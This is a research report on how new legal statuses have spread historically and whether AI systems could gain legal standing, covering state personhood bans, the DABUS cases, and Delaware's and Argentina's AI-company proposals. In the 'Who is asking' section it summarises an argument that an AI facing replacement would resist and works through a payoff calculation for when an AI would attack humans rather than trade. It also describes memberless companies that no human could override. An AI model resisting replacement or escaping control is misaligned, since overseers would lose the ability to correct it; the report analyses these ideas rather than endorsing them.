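Much of this shrinkage is an illusion, because any recent reform that has finished must have been fast. A reform that began in 1977, for example, has not had 88 years to finish. A fairer test is to count how many reforms covered every state within 20 years. None of the four that began before 1900 did, if interracial marriage is dated from 1780. Of those that began after 1975, the LLC and same-sex marriage did. The benefit corporation still has a few years left, and the low-profit LLC, with eight states after 18 years, will almost certainly miss the deadline. This is weak evidence that recognition has sped up, and one of the two successes, the LLC, was a business form that faced little opposition.

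The route to national law also matters. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling bound every state at once, while wives' property rights had to pass one state legislature at a time. Most states acted much sooner than the last one. According to Fernández's dates, more than half had given wives both rights by 1874, 28 years after Massachusetts. If a majority of states counts as settled recognition, it took 38 years from the first New York bill of 1836, well below the earlier upper limit of 62 years.

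Progress on a single reform can stall and then speed up. Almost no women could vote in national elections in 1880, but by 1930 more than thirty countries had given them the vote on equal terms with men. In the United States, no further states adopted women's suffrage between 1896 and 1910 (Lange 2015, *Western Suffrage*). A forecaster in 1895 might have expected the whole country to follow soon, while one extrapolating from the previous decade in 1909 would have expected almost no change.

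First recognition is not clearly getting faster. Animal personhood took 22 or 23 years from the first organised demand and nature's rights took 36, compared with 21 years for women's suffrage, from the Seneca Falls convention to Wyoming's grant of the vote. Once one jurisdiction has granted a status, however, that status may now spread to others faster than it used to.

### More explanations than cases

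Even the best of these studies have less evidence than they appear to. Geddes and Lueck's 357 observations follow the same 48 states from census to census, and each state adopted both laws only once, so the data contain at most 44 reforms. Saiegh's disagreement with Aidt and Franck involves hundreds of constituencies and thousands of recorded riots, but only one election. *Votes for Women*, a review of the economic research, concludes that no single theory explains women's suffrage in the United States.

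Comparing different kinds of rights-holder is harder still. The table lists thirteen triggers and brakes, which could combine in 8,192 ways, but there have been perhaps a dozen separate campaigns. Several triggers also tend to occur together, as war, unrest and new constitutions do, and anyone looking back at a successful campaign can find at least one trigger. These factors can justify moving a forecast slightly from the base rate, but nobody can calculate how far.

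| Trigger or brake | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Speeds up:** gains for existing rights-holders | Wives' property, LLCs | Abolition in the British colonies |
| Competition between parties | Women's vote in Québec | Women's vote in much of Latin America before the Second World War |
| Threat of unrest | Haiti, perhaps Britain's 1832 Reform Act | Women's vote in New Zealand |
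| War or a new constitution | Abolition in the United States, nature's rights in Ecuador | No vote for French women after the First World War |
| Copying | Women's vote across countries | Wives' property across US states |
| Negotiated settlement | Te Urewera, Whanganui River, Taranaki Maunga | Most other settlements in New Zealand |
| Official review | Crabs and octopuses, English wives' wages | British slave trade after 1789 |
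| **Slows down:** losses for owners | Slavery, zoo elephants | Wives' property |
| Partial rights already in place | Wives in community property states | Wives in states with special courts for marriage settlements |
| Fear of endless lawsuits | Happy the elephant, the Ganges | Wild animals in Ecuador |
| Judges who defer to legislators | Animal personhood in the United States | Animal personhood in Argentina |
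| Backlash against an early win | Lake Erie, perhaps same-sex marriage in 2004 | Women's vote in Wyoming, which survived |
| No voice of one's own | Animal personhood, nature's rights | Protection from cruelty, recognition of sentience |

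## How far have claims made for AI systems themselves got?

No legislature or court is known to have made an AI system a legal person, and four American states have passed laws to prevent it. People have discussed the idea since the 1960s, but for most of that time it was a thought experiment and nobody campaigned for it.

### When did anyone first ask?

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote about the "civil rights of robots" in 1964, in *Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?*, but he didn't ask for a law. He argued that no discovery could settle whether a robot that behaved like a person was conscious, so people would have to decide. He preferred to decide in the robot's favour, because discriminating against robots for their hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating against people for their skin colour.

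In *Frankenstein Unbound* (1981), the Israeli political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig looked for an existing legal category to cover intelligent machines that cause harm. He considered treating them as defective products, dangerous animals, slaves, children, agents and, finally, full legal persons. He didn't campaign for any of these options.

*The Rights of Robots* (1988) came closer to a demand. Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's courts, argued that robots could come to hold legal rights and that the law should take the possibility seriously. They drew on Christopher Stone's argument for the rights of nature and on Asian traditions that give less importance to the boundary between living and non-living things.

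In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum considered two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI system would serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else. Solum answered the objection that it could not pay for its mistakes by saying that it could be insured. In the second, an AI system claims the protection of the US constitution's ban on involuntary servitude. Solum thought the answer should depend on how such systems behaved and on what science had learned about how minds work. He did not argue that the AI systems of 1992 should be trustees or have this protection.

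The start date must be the date of a demand for a specific legal status, which on a strict reading rules out Putnam, Lehman-Wilzig and Solum. For moral claims, 1988 is the best candidate, although even the work from that year is partly a forecast. Counting Putnam's essay would move the start to 1964. No official body proposed a status for practical reasons until 2017.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

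On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 to ask the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for new rules on robots. Members asked it to consider several ways of paying for the damage robots cause, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. They also suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons". This status would make the robots responsible for making good any damage they did, and the proposal was not based on what robots might deserve.

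In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against giving robots legal status. They argued that none of the existing models would work. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity. If they had the status of companies, humans would have to direct them. The experts also thought politicians had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

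The Commission left electronic persons out of the AI strategy it published that month. In 2019 an expert group it had appointed concluded that the status was unnecessary, because the law could hold existing persons responsible for harm caused by AI systems. Parliament, the proposal's only official sponsor, reversed its position in October 2020, less than four years after making the proposal, when it passed a resolution stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

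### Sophia's citizenship

Saudi Arabia announced the robot Sophia's "citizenship" at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2017. The announcement does not count as first recognition, which requires a law or a court ruling. The government is not known to have issued a decree or changed its nationality law, and nobody specified which rights the robot had gained. Hanson Robotics continued to own the robot and take it to events. Even the orthodox view of personhood requires an entity to have at least one right or duty, and it is hard to name one that Sophia has.

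AI systems are therefore still waiting, whichever start date is used.

| Status sought | Start date | Recognition | First or settled | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights for AI systems for their own sake | 1964 or 1988 | None by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 62 or 38 |
| "Electronic person" status, to make robots liable | 2017 | None by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 9 |

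### Inventors and authors

The best-known lawsuits over the legal status of AI were not attempts to win rights for an AI system. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in more than a dozen countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. But he wanted to own the patents himself, on the grounds that he owned DABUS.

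In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be an "individual", which in the patent statute means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in April 2023. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously that December, adding that owning DABUS gave him no right to a patent on what it produced. An Australian judge had accepted DABUS as an inventor in July 2021, but an appeal court reversed this the following April, and Australia's highest court refused to take the case. Germany's top civil court compromised in 2024 by letting Thaler name himself as the inventor and mention that he had used DABUS.

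In July 2021, South Africa granted a patent that listed DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks that the forms are in order but does not examine whether an invention qualifies. The patent belongs to Thaler, and DABUS gained no right or duty from being listed, so this isn't first recognition either.

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, naming another of his systems as its author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, noting that American copyright law bases the length of protection on the author's life and provides for the author's heirs, rules that make little sense for a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

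These defeats are weak evidence about how judges would treat a claim to personhood. The judges were interpreting statutes whose drafters had assumed that inventors and authors were human, and did not have to consider whether an AI system deserved anything. Counting Thaler's losses alongside the elephants' would make the record on AI personhood look longer than it is.

### The state bans

Idaho passed the first American ban on AI personhood eight months before ChatGPT came out, in a law mainly about nature and animals. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’* reports that the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from giving natural resources the rights of a person as a way to protect the environment. The House passed the bill 50 to 17 and the Senate 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March 2022 (LegiScan, *ID H0720*,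 2022).

| State | In force | What the law provides | What it covers besides AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 1 July 2022 | The listed things "shall not be granted personhood" | Environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects |
| North Dakota | 12 April 2023 | The legal term "person" does not include them | Environmental elements, animals, inanimate objects |
| Utah | 1 May 2024 | No governmental entity may grant or recognise their "legal personhood" | Ten categories, including water, land, plants, animals and weather |
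| Tennessee | Enacted April 2026 | The legal term "person" does not include them | Algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" |

The laws do not all exclude the same thing, so their wording matters. Utah's is the most thorough because the Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or any other person, which covers a company's status as well as a citizen's. Idaho's law, as reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, does not define personhood, but it preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* amended the state's general definition of "person", which still includes organisations.

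Tennessee's law is the only one of the four written specifically about machines. Its sponsors cited AI-powered robots appointed as chief executives and chatbots put forward for public office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). They had also proposed excluding machines from the legal meaning of "life", but the official description of the enacted version on FastDemocracy mentions only "person". The Senate passed the bill by 26 votes to 6 and the House by 93 to 2 (AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Personhood Bill SB 837 2026* (2026)).

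None of these laws appears to forbid a statute against mistreating AI systems. Oregon's cruelty law protects horses without making them legal persons, and a law against abusing companion robots could work the same way. A forecast that counts protection from abuse as recognition could therefore come true even in a state that bans legal personhood for AI.

### Bills still to be decided

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) counts 12 states where legislators had introduced bills to ban AI personhood by September 2026, including the four that passed them. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, November 2026) counts "at least four" bans, and no later ban is known.

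Recent bills go further than the early laws. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system can be considered conscious or self-aware, and Missouri's would class AI systems as "non-sentient entities" for all purposes under state law. A Wisconsin bill would have barred AI systems from marrying. Oklahoma's House approved a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by September. The bill's sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said that AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would" (SAN, *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*). In Kentucky, the Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill in September that would prevent AI from being considered a person or used to avoid criminal liability (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

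Many of these bills share a source. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had copied Utah's list of 11 prohibited categories. Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and the bill's sponsor was responding to what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". In several states the main dispute was about rivers, not AI, so a dozen bills reflect far fewer than a dozen independent judgments about AI.

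Because AI systems had no rights to lose, the bans mainly constrain judges, who might otherwise extend the word "person" to AI, as campaigners have asked them to do for animals. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) sued to overturn Utah's law, arguing that legislators cannot dictate legal conclusions to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026. Even if the ban survives, Utah's legislators can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

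None of the laws or bills expires or requires a review if the science changes. The Regulatory Review suggests that bans lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. That seems a reasonable compromise, since it would block AI personhood now without assuming that AI will never change.

### Who is asking for AI rights?

The moral claim has few organised supporters. The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR), a small American group that counts chatbots among its leaders, wants protection for AI systems in case some of them are conscious. Brakel notes that UFAIR wants more than the legal powers a company has. The Sentience Institute, the research group that published Anthis and Anthis's history of British abolition, argues that legal rights made excluded humans better off and would probably do the same for other sentient beings. The argument depends on AI systems being sentient, which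 most people dispute.

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, makes the practical case for AI rights without relying on consciousness. It considers future AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and pursue their own goals. Under present law, such a system would be its maker's property. If its goals overlapped only 40% with its owner's, the owner would want to replace it with a system whose goals overlapped 80%. The system would expect this and have a reason to resist, which would give humans a reason to act against it sooner. Both sides would do better by keeping the peace, but neither could trust the other to do so, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

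Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AI system would do little to prevent conflict with humans, because the system already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off would not help much either, since humans could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more powerful. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. Humans might then provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and the prospect of many more would give both sides a reason not to fight.

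Whether an AI system does better by keeping the peace depends on how likely an attack is to succeed, how much trade brings in and how long the trade lasts. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a system could seize resources worth 100 by attacking, with a 50% chance of success, and would get nothing if it failed. The attack is worth 50 on average, so if trade brings in 5 a year, peace is the better choice if the system expects more than ten years of trade. If the system grew strong enough to win 95% of the time, and human work lost so much value that trade brought in only 1 a year, it would have to expect more than 95 years of trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that even a system better than humans at everything would gain by leaving less valuable tasks to them. That gives the system a reason to trade, but doesn't show that trade would be worth more than an attack. They accept that their proposal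 would not prevent every conflict.

### Who is against?

The most common objection is that the company behind a machine would escape liability, which Chesterman raised about self-driving cars. Brakel warns that companies could do this deliberately by leaving their riskiest decisions to an AI system and letting it fail when things went wrong. There is some evidence that companies would try. When a mother sued Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide, the company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech and that product-liability law did not apply to it. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) recounts that a federal judge accepted neither argument in May 2025. The company was claiming protection for itself and its users, not for the chatbot, but a chatbot with legal personality would have given it another defence.

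Pope Leo XIV takes a similar view in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), insisting that the people who design and deploy AI systems must remain accountable for them. *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally* (Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale, 2024) goes further and argues that machines are not the kind of thing that can be given or denied rights. It argues that the best comparison is with the rights of companies, which it says have mostly weakened workers, consumers and voters.

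AI systems can be copied, which creates a problem that no earlier rights-holder posed. If AI systems could vote, a company could create a million voters overnight. AI systems could also flood public debate at almost no cost, and Brakel expects that systems with a right to free speech would challenge even a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. These are strong reasons not to give AI systems political rights, but they matter less for a right to enforce a contract, where the worry is that AI systems could use property to accumulate power.

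Hoel and Aguirre reject both routes to personhood. They think a natural person must have a single, lasting consciousness, and that current neural networks probably have none. They argue that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because many copies run at once. They also oppose company-style status because they expect almost any right to lead to more, until AI systems displace humans. They want humans to control every AI system, and courts to be able to read the reasons for its decisions. Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published Brakel's essay, so the essay and this paper are not independent of each other. Unlike Ohio's bill, the paper does not rule out machine consciousness altogether. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel calls it inappropriate to refuse personhood merely because a system is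 made of silicon.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, warned in a 2025 essay that companies would soon be able to build systems that merely seem conscious. He argued that many users would believe these systems were conscious and start campaigning for AI rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to avoid building systems that give this impression.

Suleyman and others also fear that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that a system can be switched off without being destroyed. If engineers save its state, they can restart it later, so the closest legal comparison is quarantine or detention before trial, which governments already impose on people who have full rights. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This is a good answer for a system that submits to the procedure, but a hostile one might escape before a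 hearing is over.

### Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported finding structures inside the model that resemble emotions and influence what it does. They cautioned that this does not show the model feels anything.

Other experts are unsure too. The Regulatory Review cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. It also notes that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. By contrast, when a reporter asked the sponsor of Ohio's bill how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he replied that humans bear God's image, a belief that more research is unlikely to change.

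### What the public thinks

In a June 2026 poll of American registered voters by Noble Predictive Insights for the news site The Center Square, 77% said AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, and 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

An older survey found more support. Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults to assume that AI able to feel pleasure and pain existed. About 33% accepted, or leaned towards accepting, that this group included at least some "persons", and about 35% thought it should have "the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some possible cases". The 2026 poll did not include that assumption and offered "tool" as the alternative, so its lower figure of 11% does not show that support has fallen.

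Sentient AI came last of the nine groups in the 2021 survey on both questions. 48% of respondents accepted that some animals are persons, and the figure for the environment was 54%, about the same as for companies. Yet of these three groups, only companies have legal personhood across the United States. On a scale from 0 to 100, respondents put the protection companies should have at 48, slightly below the 50 they gave sentient AI. They rated the protection companies already have at 80, the highest of any group. Public sympathy has evidently not decided who gets legal status, so the low support for AI rights is weaker evidence against early recognition than it seems, especially if AI systems can get a company's powers without anyone having to argue that they deserve them.

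## Could AI gain legal standing through company law first?

A company can already own property, make contracts and go to court, so anyone who controls a company can use those powers through it. In an AI-run company, an AI system makes the decisions with little or no human management. The system could therefore use the company's legal powers without anyone having to convince a judge that it deserved rights of its own.

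Businesses have begun to let AI manage them on a small scale. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna decides what to stock, sets prices and hires staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). An ordinary business can already delegate these decisions to software because its owners are still responsible for it. It is less clear whether a business could have no owners at all.

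### A company with no members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern thinks AI could gain legal standing through company law first. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Bayern argued that the digital currency Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. The software would still need a legal form, and Bayern suggested a limited liability company (LLC) with no members, as an LLC's owners are usually called.

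An LLC suits this purpose because its rules come mostly from its operating agreement, a private contract that the law lets members write largely as they please. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) describes how to use that freedom to put an AI system in control of an LLC. Suppose Ana forms an LLC to rent out online storage, as its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular AI system decides. She transfers the AI system and some money to the LLC, so that the company owns the software that directs it. Finally, she resigns as a member. The company still exists and the agreement still binds it, but no human has the power to change either.

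The argument rests mostly on the operating agreement. Contracts often depend on outside facts, as when a rent rises with an inflation index. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can also depend on the state of a computer program, so that the company buys when the program outputs "buy". A court that enforced this would be enforcing a contract, without granting the program any rights. The AI system could still have, in effect, many of the private-law rights of a legal person. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's response from the perspective of Swiss law, describes the result as de facto legal personhood.

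Ana's resignation is the most doubtful step. State laws commonly dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. The company could continue after she resigned if state law let the operating agreement override this rule. Otherwise, it would end unless Ana found a way round the rule, perhaps by having two LLCs own each other so that each always had a member.

### Would courts allow it?

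One objection comes from agency law, the rules on when one party can act for another. Powell points out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be an agent, which seems to stop an AI system from signing a contract on a company's behalf. Bayern tries to avoid this problem by using the program's output to define what the company itself does, so that the program isn't an agent. A bank or supplier may not care about the distinction and could still refuse to deal with a company that has no human to sign for it.

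Other critics expect judges to block such companies somehow, because the idea is so far from legal experience, because they fear machines taking over, or because the law exists to serve humans. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) rejects all three arguments. In a shorter piece for an Oxford law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only if they all agree. Those members would almost never agree, so they would have no more control than members who did not exist.

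This is a good argument that a ban on memberless companies would be easy to evade, but it is less convincing as a prediction. Even powerless members give a court someone to question and perhaps to blame, and a judge who disliked both arrangements could treat both as shams.

Bayern also argues that a single permissive state would be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts judge a company's internal organisation by the law of the state where it was formed, so a memberless company from one state could probably operate in the others. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern said that these structures already work and that regulators would find them very hard to prevent.

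According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state said in 2025 that an AI system probably could not start an LLC, because the rules assume some human involvement. That doesn't refute Bayern, whose method relies on a human to start the company and then leave. But no court is known to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so Bayern's claim that the law already allows one remains untested after 12 years.

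There may be no test case because few founders want to give up the profits as well as the control, as Ana does when she resigns. New business forms have usually won quick approval because existing rights-holders stood to gain from them, and a company without owners has nobody to lobby for it. Both of the recent government proposals offer people a way to limit their liability or make money, so they have a better chance of becoming law.

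### Argentina's automated companies

By early July 2026, Argentina's government had sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. President Javier Milei had promoted the idea of "non-human corporations", and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, was behind the bill. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposed type of company run by AI agents or robots. The company could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. The bill would also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) that run wholly or partly by themselves, and let companies use AI systems to make management decisions.

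Reports disagree about how much human involvement the original draft required. Citing legal analyses, Stanciuc reports that even the draft's most autonomous format, modelled on a DAO, needed two humans: a legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the draft did not require a responsible human. Both accounts could be accurate, because the person who signs documents and the person who answers for the company's first debts may have no responsibility for what an algorithm later decides.

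That gap in responsibility was a major worry for opponents. Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General* records a committee hearing on 11 August with twelve invited speakers. Ricardo Nissen, a specialist in company law, said the bill's only use was to let business owners avoid answering for anything. The head of the government's financial intelligence unit replied that its controls on money laundering would remain. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders were leaving Argentina because Delaware's laws suited them better.

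The government gave way on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, so that someone would be liable if one of them caused a disaster. The change may be less strict than it sounds, although iProfesional called it radical. Bullrich suggested that the company's governing body include at least one juristic person with the skill to control automated systems. A juristic person can be another company, so one automated company might supervise another unless the final wording requires a human at the end of the chain.

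The wording was still under discussion at that point, and the bill was in committee. Senators were not due to vote on it before the second week of September.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware began with the General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), a resolution that directed the state's AI Commission and secretary of state to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which companies may operate under relaxed rules. The House passed the resolution on 26 June 2025, the day it was introduced, and the governor signed it within a month. Delaware News, the state's press service, announced that the commission would draft the legislation.

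Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, presented the plan to a national audience in July 2026. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) argues that AI agents will do business whatever the law provides, and that a legal form would make them traceable and give victims someone to sue. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) points out a conflict of interest, since Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the trial and Nay's company is developing its framework.

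Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees from companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would bring in more revenue.

Under a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would be a separate legal person with an AI agent as its manager. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The draft directly addresses Powell's objection by making the manager an agent of the company and broadening the definition of "person" to include an AI agent in that role.

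However, the draft rules out Bayern's memberless company. Each AIC must have exactly one member, which cannot be another AIC. If the member disappears, the company dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot override this rule.

The trial would be narrower than publicly described. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that the member could be a person or an entity, but under the draft, only organisations formed in Delaware could join the trial. An AIC could also do business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity and not an individual, so as an AIC, Luna's shop could not sell to its customers.

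A committee of ten voting members and four non-voting legislators would choose the participants. The voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, or their delegates. The committee could exempt participants from particular state rules if the agency in charge agreed, but criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. Each test could last up to 24 months, and officials could end it early. Applicants would have to show that they could shut down their AI agent.

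### Who pays when the agent makes a mistake?

The main attraction for businesses is the liability shield. The member would not normally owe an AIC's debts if the company had enough capital when the harm occurred. The member would lose this protection by using the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

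Under the draft, a company has "enough capital" only if, among other things, its assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by the secretary of state, and it holds at least that minimum in cash. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC that owed $400,000 would need more than $500,000 in assets, at least $100,000 of it in cash.

Suppose the company passes this test, and its agent then makes a mistake that costs a supplier $5 million. The shield should protect the member. But another clause requires the member to add money whenever the company lacks enough capital, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, that clause would require the member to make up the shortfall caused by the claim, which would cancel the protection. The drafters presumably did not intend this, since John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who did most of the drafting, described the shield to Spotlight Delaware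 as the reason to take part.

The draft deals more neatly with the many legal claims that depend on what a defendant knew or intended. It is unclear how a court would establish either for software, so the draft presumes that an AI agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended any consequence a sensible human would have foreseen. A company therefore could not easily escape a fraud claim by arguing that its AI manager is incapable of knowing or intending anything.

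Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the liability shield applies, that the state does not endorse the business, and when the test will end. It would also have to explain how to complain and that any dispute must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery. The public would learn much less, because the draft exempts the records that participants give the state from Delaware's freedom of information law. Nobody could appeal against the committee's decisions in court.

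### Opposition and timetable

James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October 2026 to ask for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he warned the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states may do with AI. The LLC spread partly because the federal government left the creation of companies to the states, so such limits could block the AIC even if Delaware's legislators wanted it. TechSpot also cites Andrew Baker, a Berkeley law professor, who considers the shield too generous and poorly justified.

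According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. It needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it would create a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC. The trial would start within six months of enactment and run for 30 months, and the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. If the governor signed it on 30 June 2027, for example, the trial would have to begin by the end of that year and the law would lapse in mid-2030.

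### Would an AI-run company count as recognition of AI?

Under the draft, an AI agent would not gain legal standing in Delaware, because the new legal person would be the company and the agent would be its manager. The company's member could retrain or replace the agent, take the profits and dissolve the company at will. The draft does not protect the agent itself, so the agent would not reach even the first of the four steps of status, protection from mistreatment, which horses have in Oregon.

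The agent would not gain standing either. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", but under the draft only the member may start a lawsuit in the company's name. American companies won many of their constitutional rights by asking for them in court, and an AI agent could not do the same if it were unable to start a case.

However, the AI agent itself would arguably be a legal person in a technical sense. On the orthodox view that Kurki describes, a single right or duty is enough for personhood. The draft states that the operating agreement binds the agent as well as the company and its member, which seems to give the agent a duty of its own. But this would be very limited recognition, because the draft sets no penalty that the agent itself would suffer for breaching that duty.

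In practice, an AI agent that manages a company could exercise some of the powers in the second step of status, the capacity to own, contract and sue. It could buy supplies, hire people and sign agreements that courts would enforce. The extent of its power depends on whether a human can overrule it. Under Delaware's draft, the agent resembles an employee whom the owner can dismiss at any moment. In Bayern's memberless company, nobody could dismiss the software, and it could use the company's money indefinitely. For most purposes, the software would then have the powers of the second step, although the law would still regard the company as the owner and the software as the company's property.

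No version reaches the third step, because none gives an AI system rights for its own sake. They all rest on practical claims.

When measuring gaps, it makes sense to treat the AI-run company as a separate status, closer to the LLC than to animal personhood. A law like Delaware's would then count as the first recognition of AI-run companies, not of AI systems as rights-holders. A statute or court ruling upholding a memberless, AI-run company would be a borderline case, and a forecast should specify in advance whether it counts. The state bans on AI personhood are also ambiguous, because they do not clearly prevent an AI system from managing a company that is itself a legal person.

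### The gaps so far

The wait for recognition could be counted from 2014, when Bayern proposed the memberless LLC. But Bayern argued that the law already allowed such companies, so the proposal was not quite a demand for a new status. The clearest demand in Delaware for a company with an AI manager and an owner is the 2025 resolution. If Delaware passed its bill in 2027, the gap would be 13 years from Bayern's essay or two years from the resolution, and the first American LLC law also took two years. Either figure would be provisional until legislators made the law permanent, because the status would otherwise lapse in 2030.

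| Status sought | Start date | Recognition | First or settled | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company run by software, with no members | 2014 | United States, no known statute or ruling by December 2026 | Still waiting | More than 12 |
| Company with an AI manager and one owner | 2025 | Delaware, bill not introduced by 19 November 2026 | Still waiting | More than 1 |
| Automated companies and DAOs | 2026 | Argentina, bill in committee in August 2026 | Still waiting in August 2026 | Less than 1 |

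## What have people forecast about AI's legal standing?

Forecasts about AI's legal standing concern at least four different events: a conscious AI system coming to exist, someone demanding rights for AI systems, a case reaching court, and a legislature or court granting a legal status. Only the last is recognition, but journalists can misreport a forecast of one of the others as a forecast of recognition.

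### Forecasts from 1988 and 2006

In *The rights of robots* (1988), McNally and Inayatullah, planners for Hawaii's courts, wrote of a "strong possibility" that robots would have rights within 25 to 50 years, or between 2013 and 2038. They adopted Christopher Stone's test for holding rights, under which a robot would have to be able to sue over harm to itself. Neither an ordinary cruelty law nor Delaware's draft for AI-run companies would meet that test.

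The forecast has not come true, but it has 12 years left to run. Nobody can score "strong possibility" exactly, but suppose it meant a 60% chance, spread evenly over the 25 years. The chance of success by now would then have been only 31%, so the lack of success in the first 13 years does not count heavily against the forecast. Someone who still trusted it would put the chance for the remaining 12 years at about 42% (28.8 divided by 68.8).

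Their other expectations had mixed results. They expected computers made from living bacteria in the early 1990s, but these did not arrive. They said they would not be surprised to see "right to life groups for robots" this century, and the United Foundation for AI Rights is close to that. They also quoted a lawyer who thought copyright law might have to change because it ties protection to an author's lifetime, the same feature that counted against Thaler in 2025.

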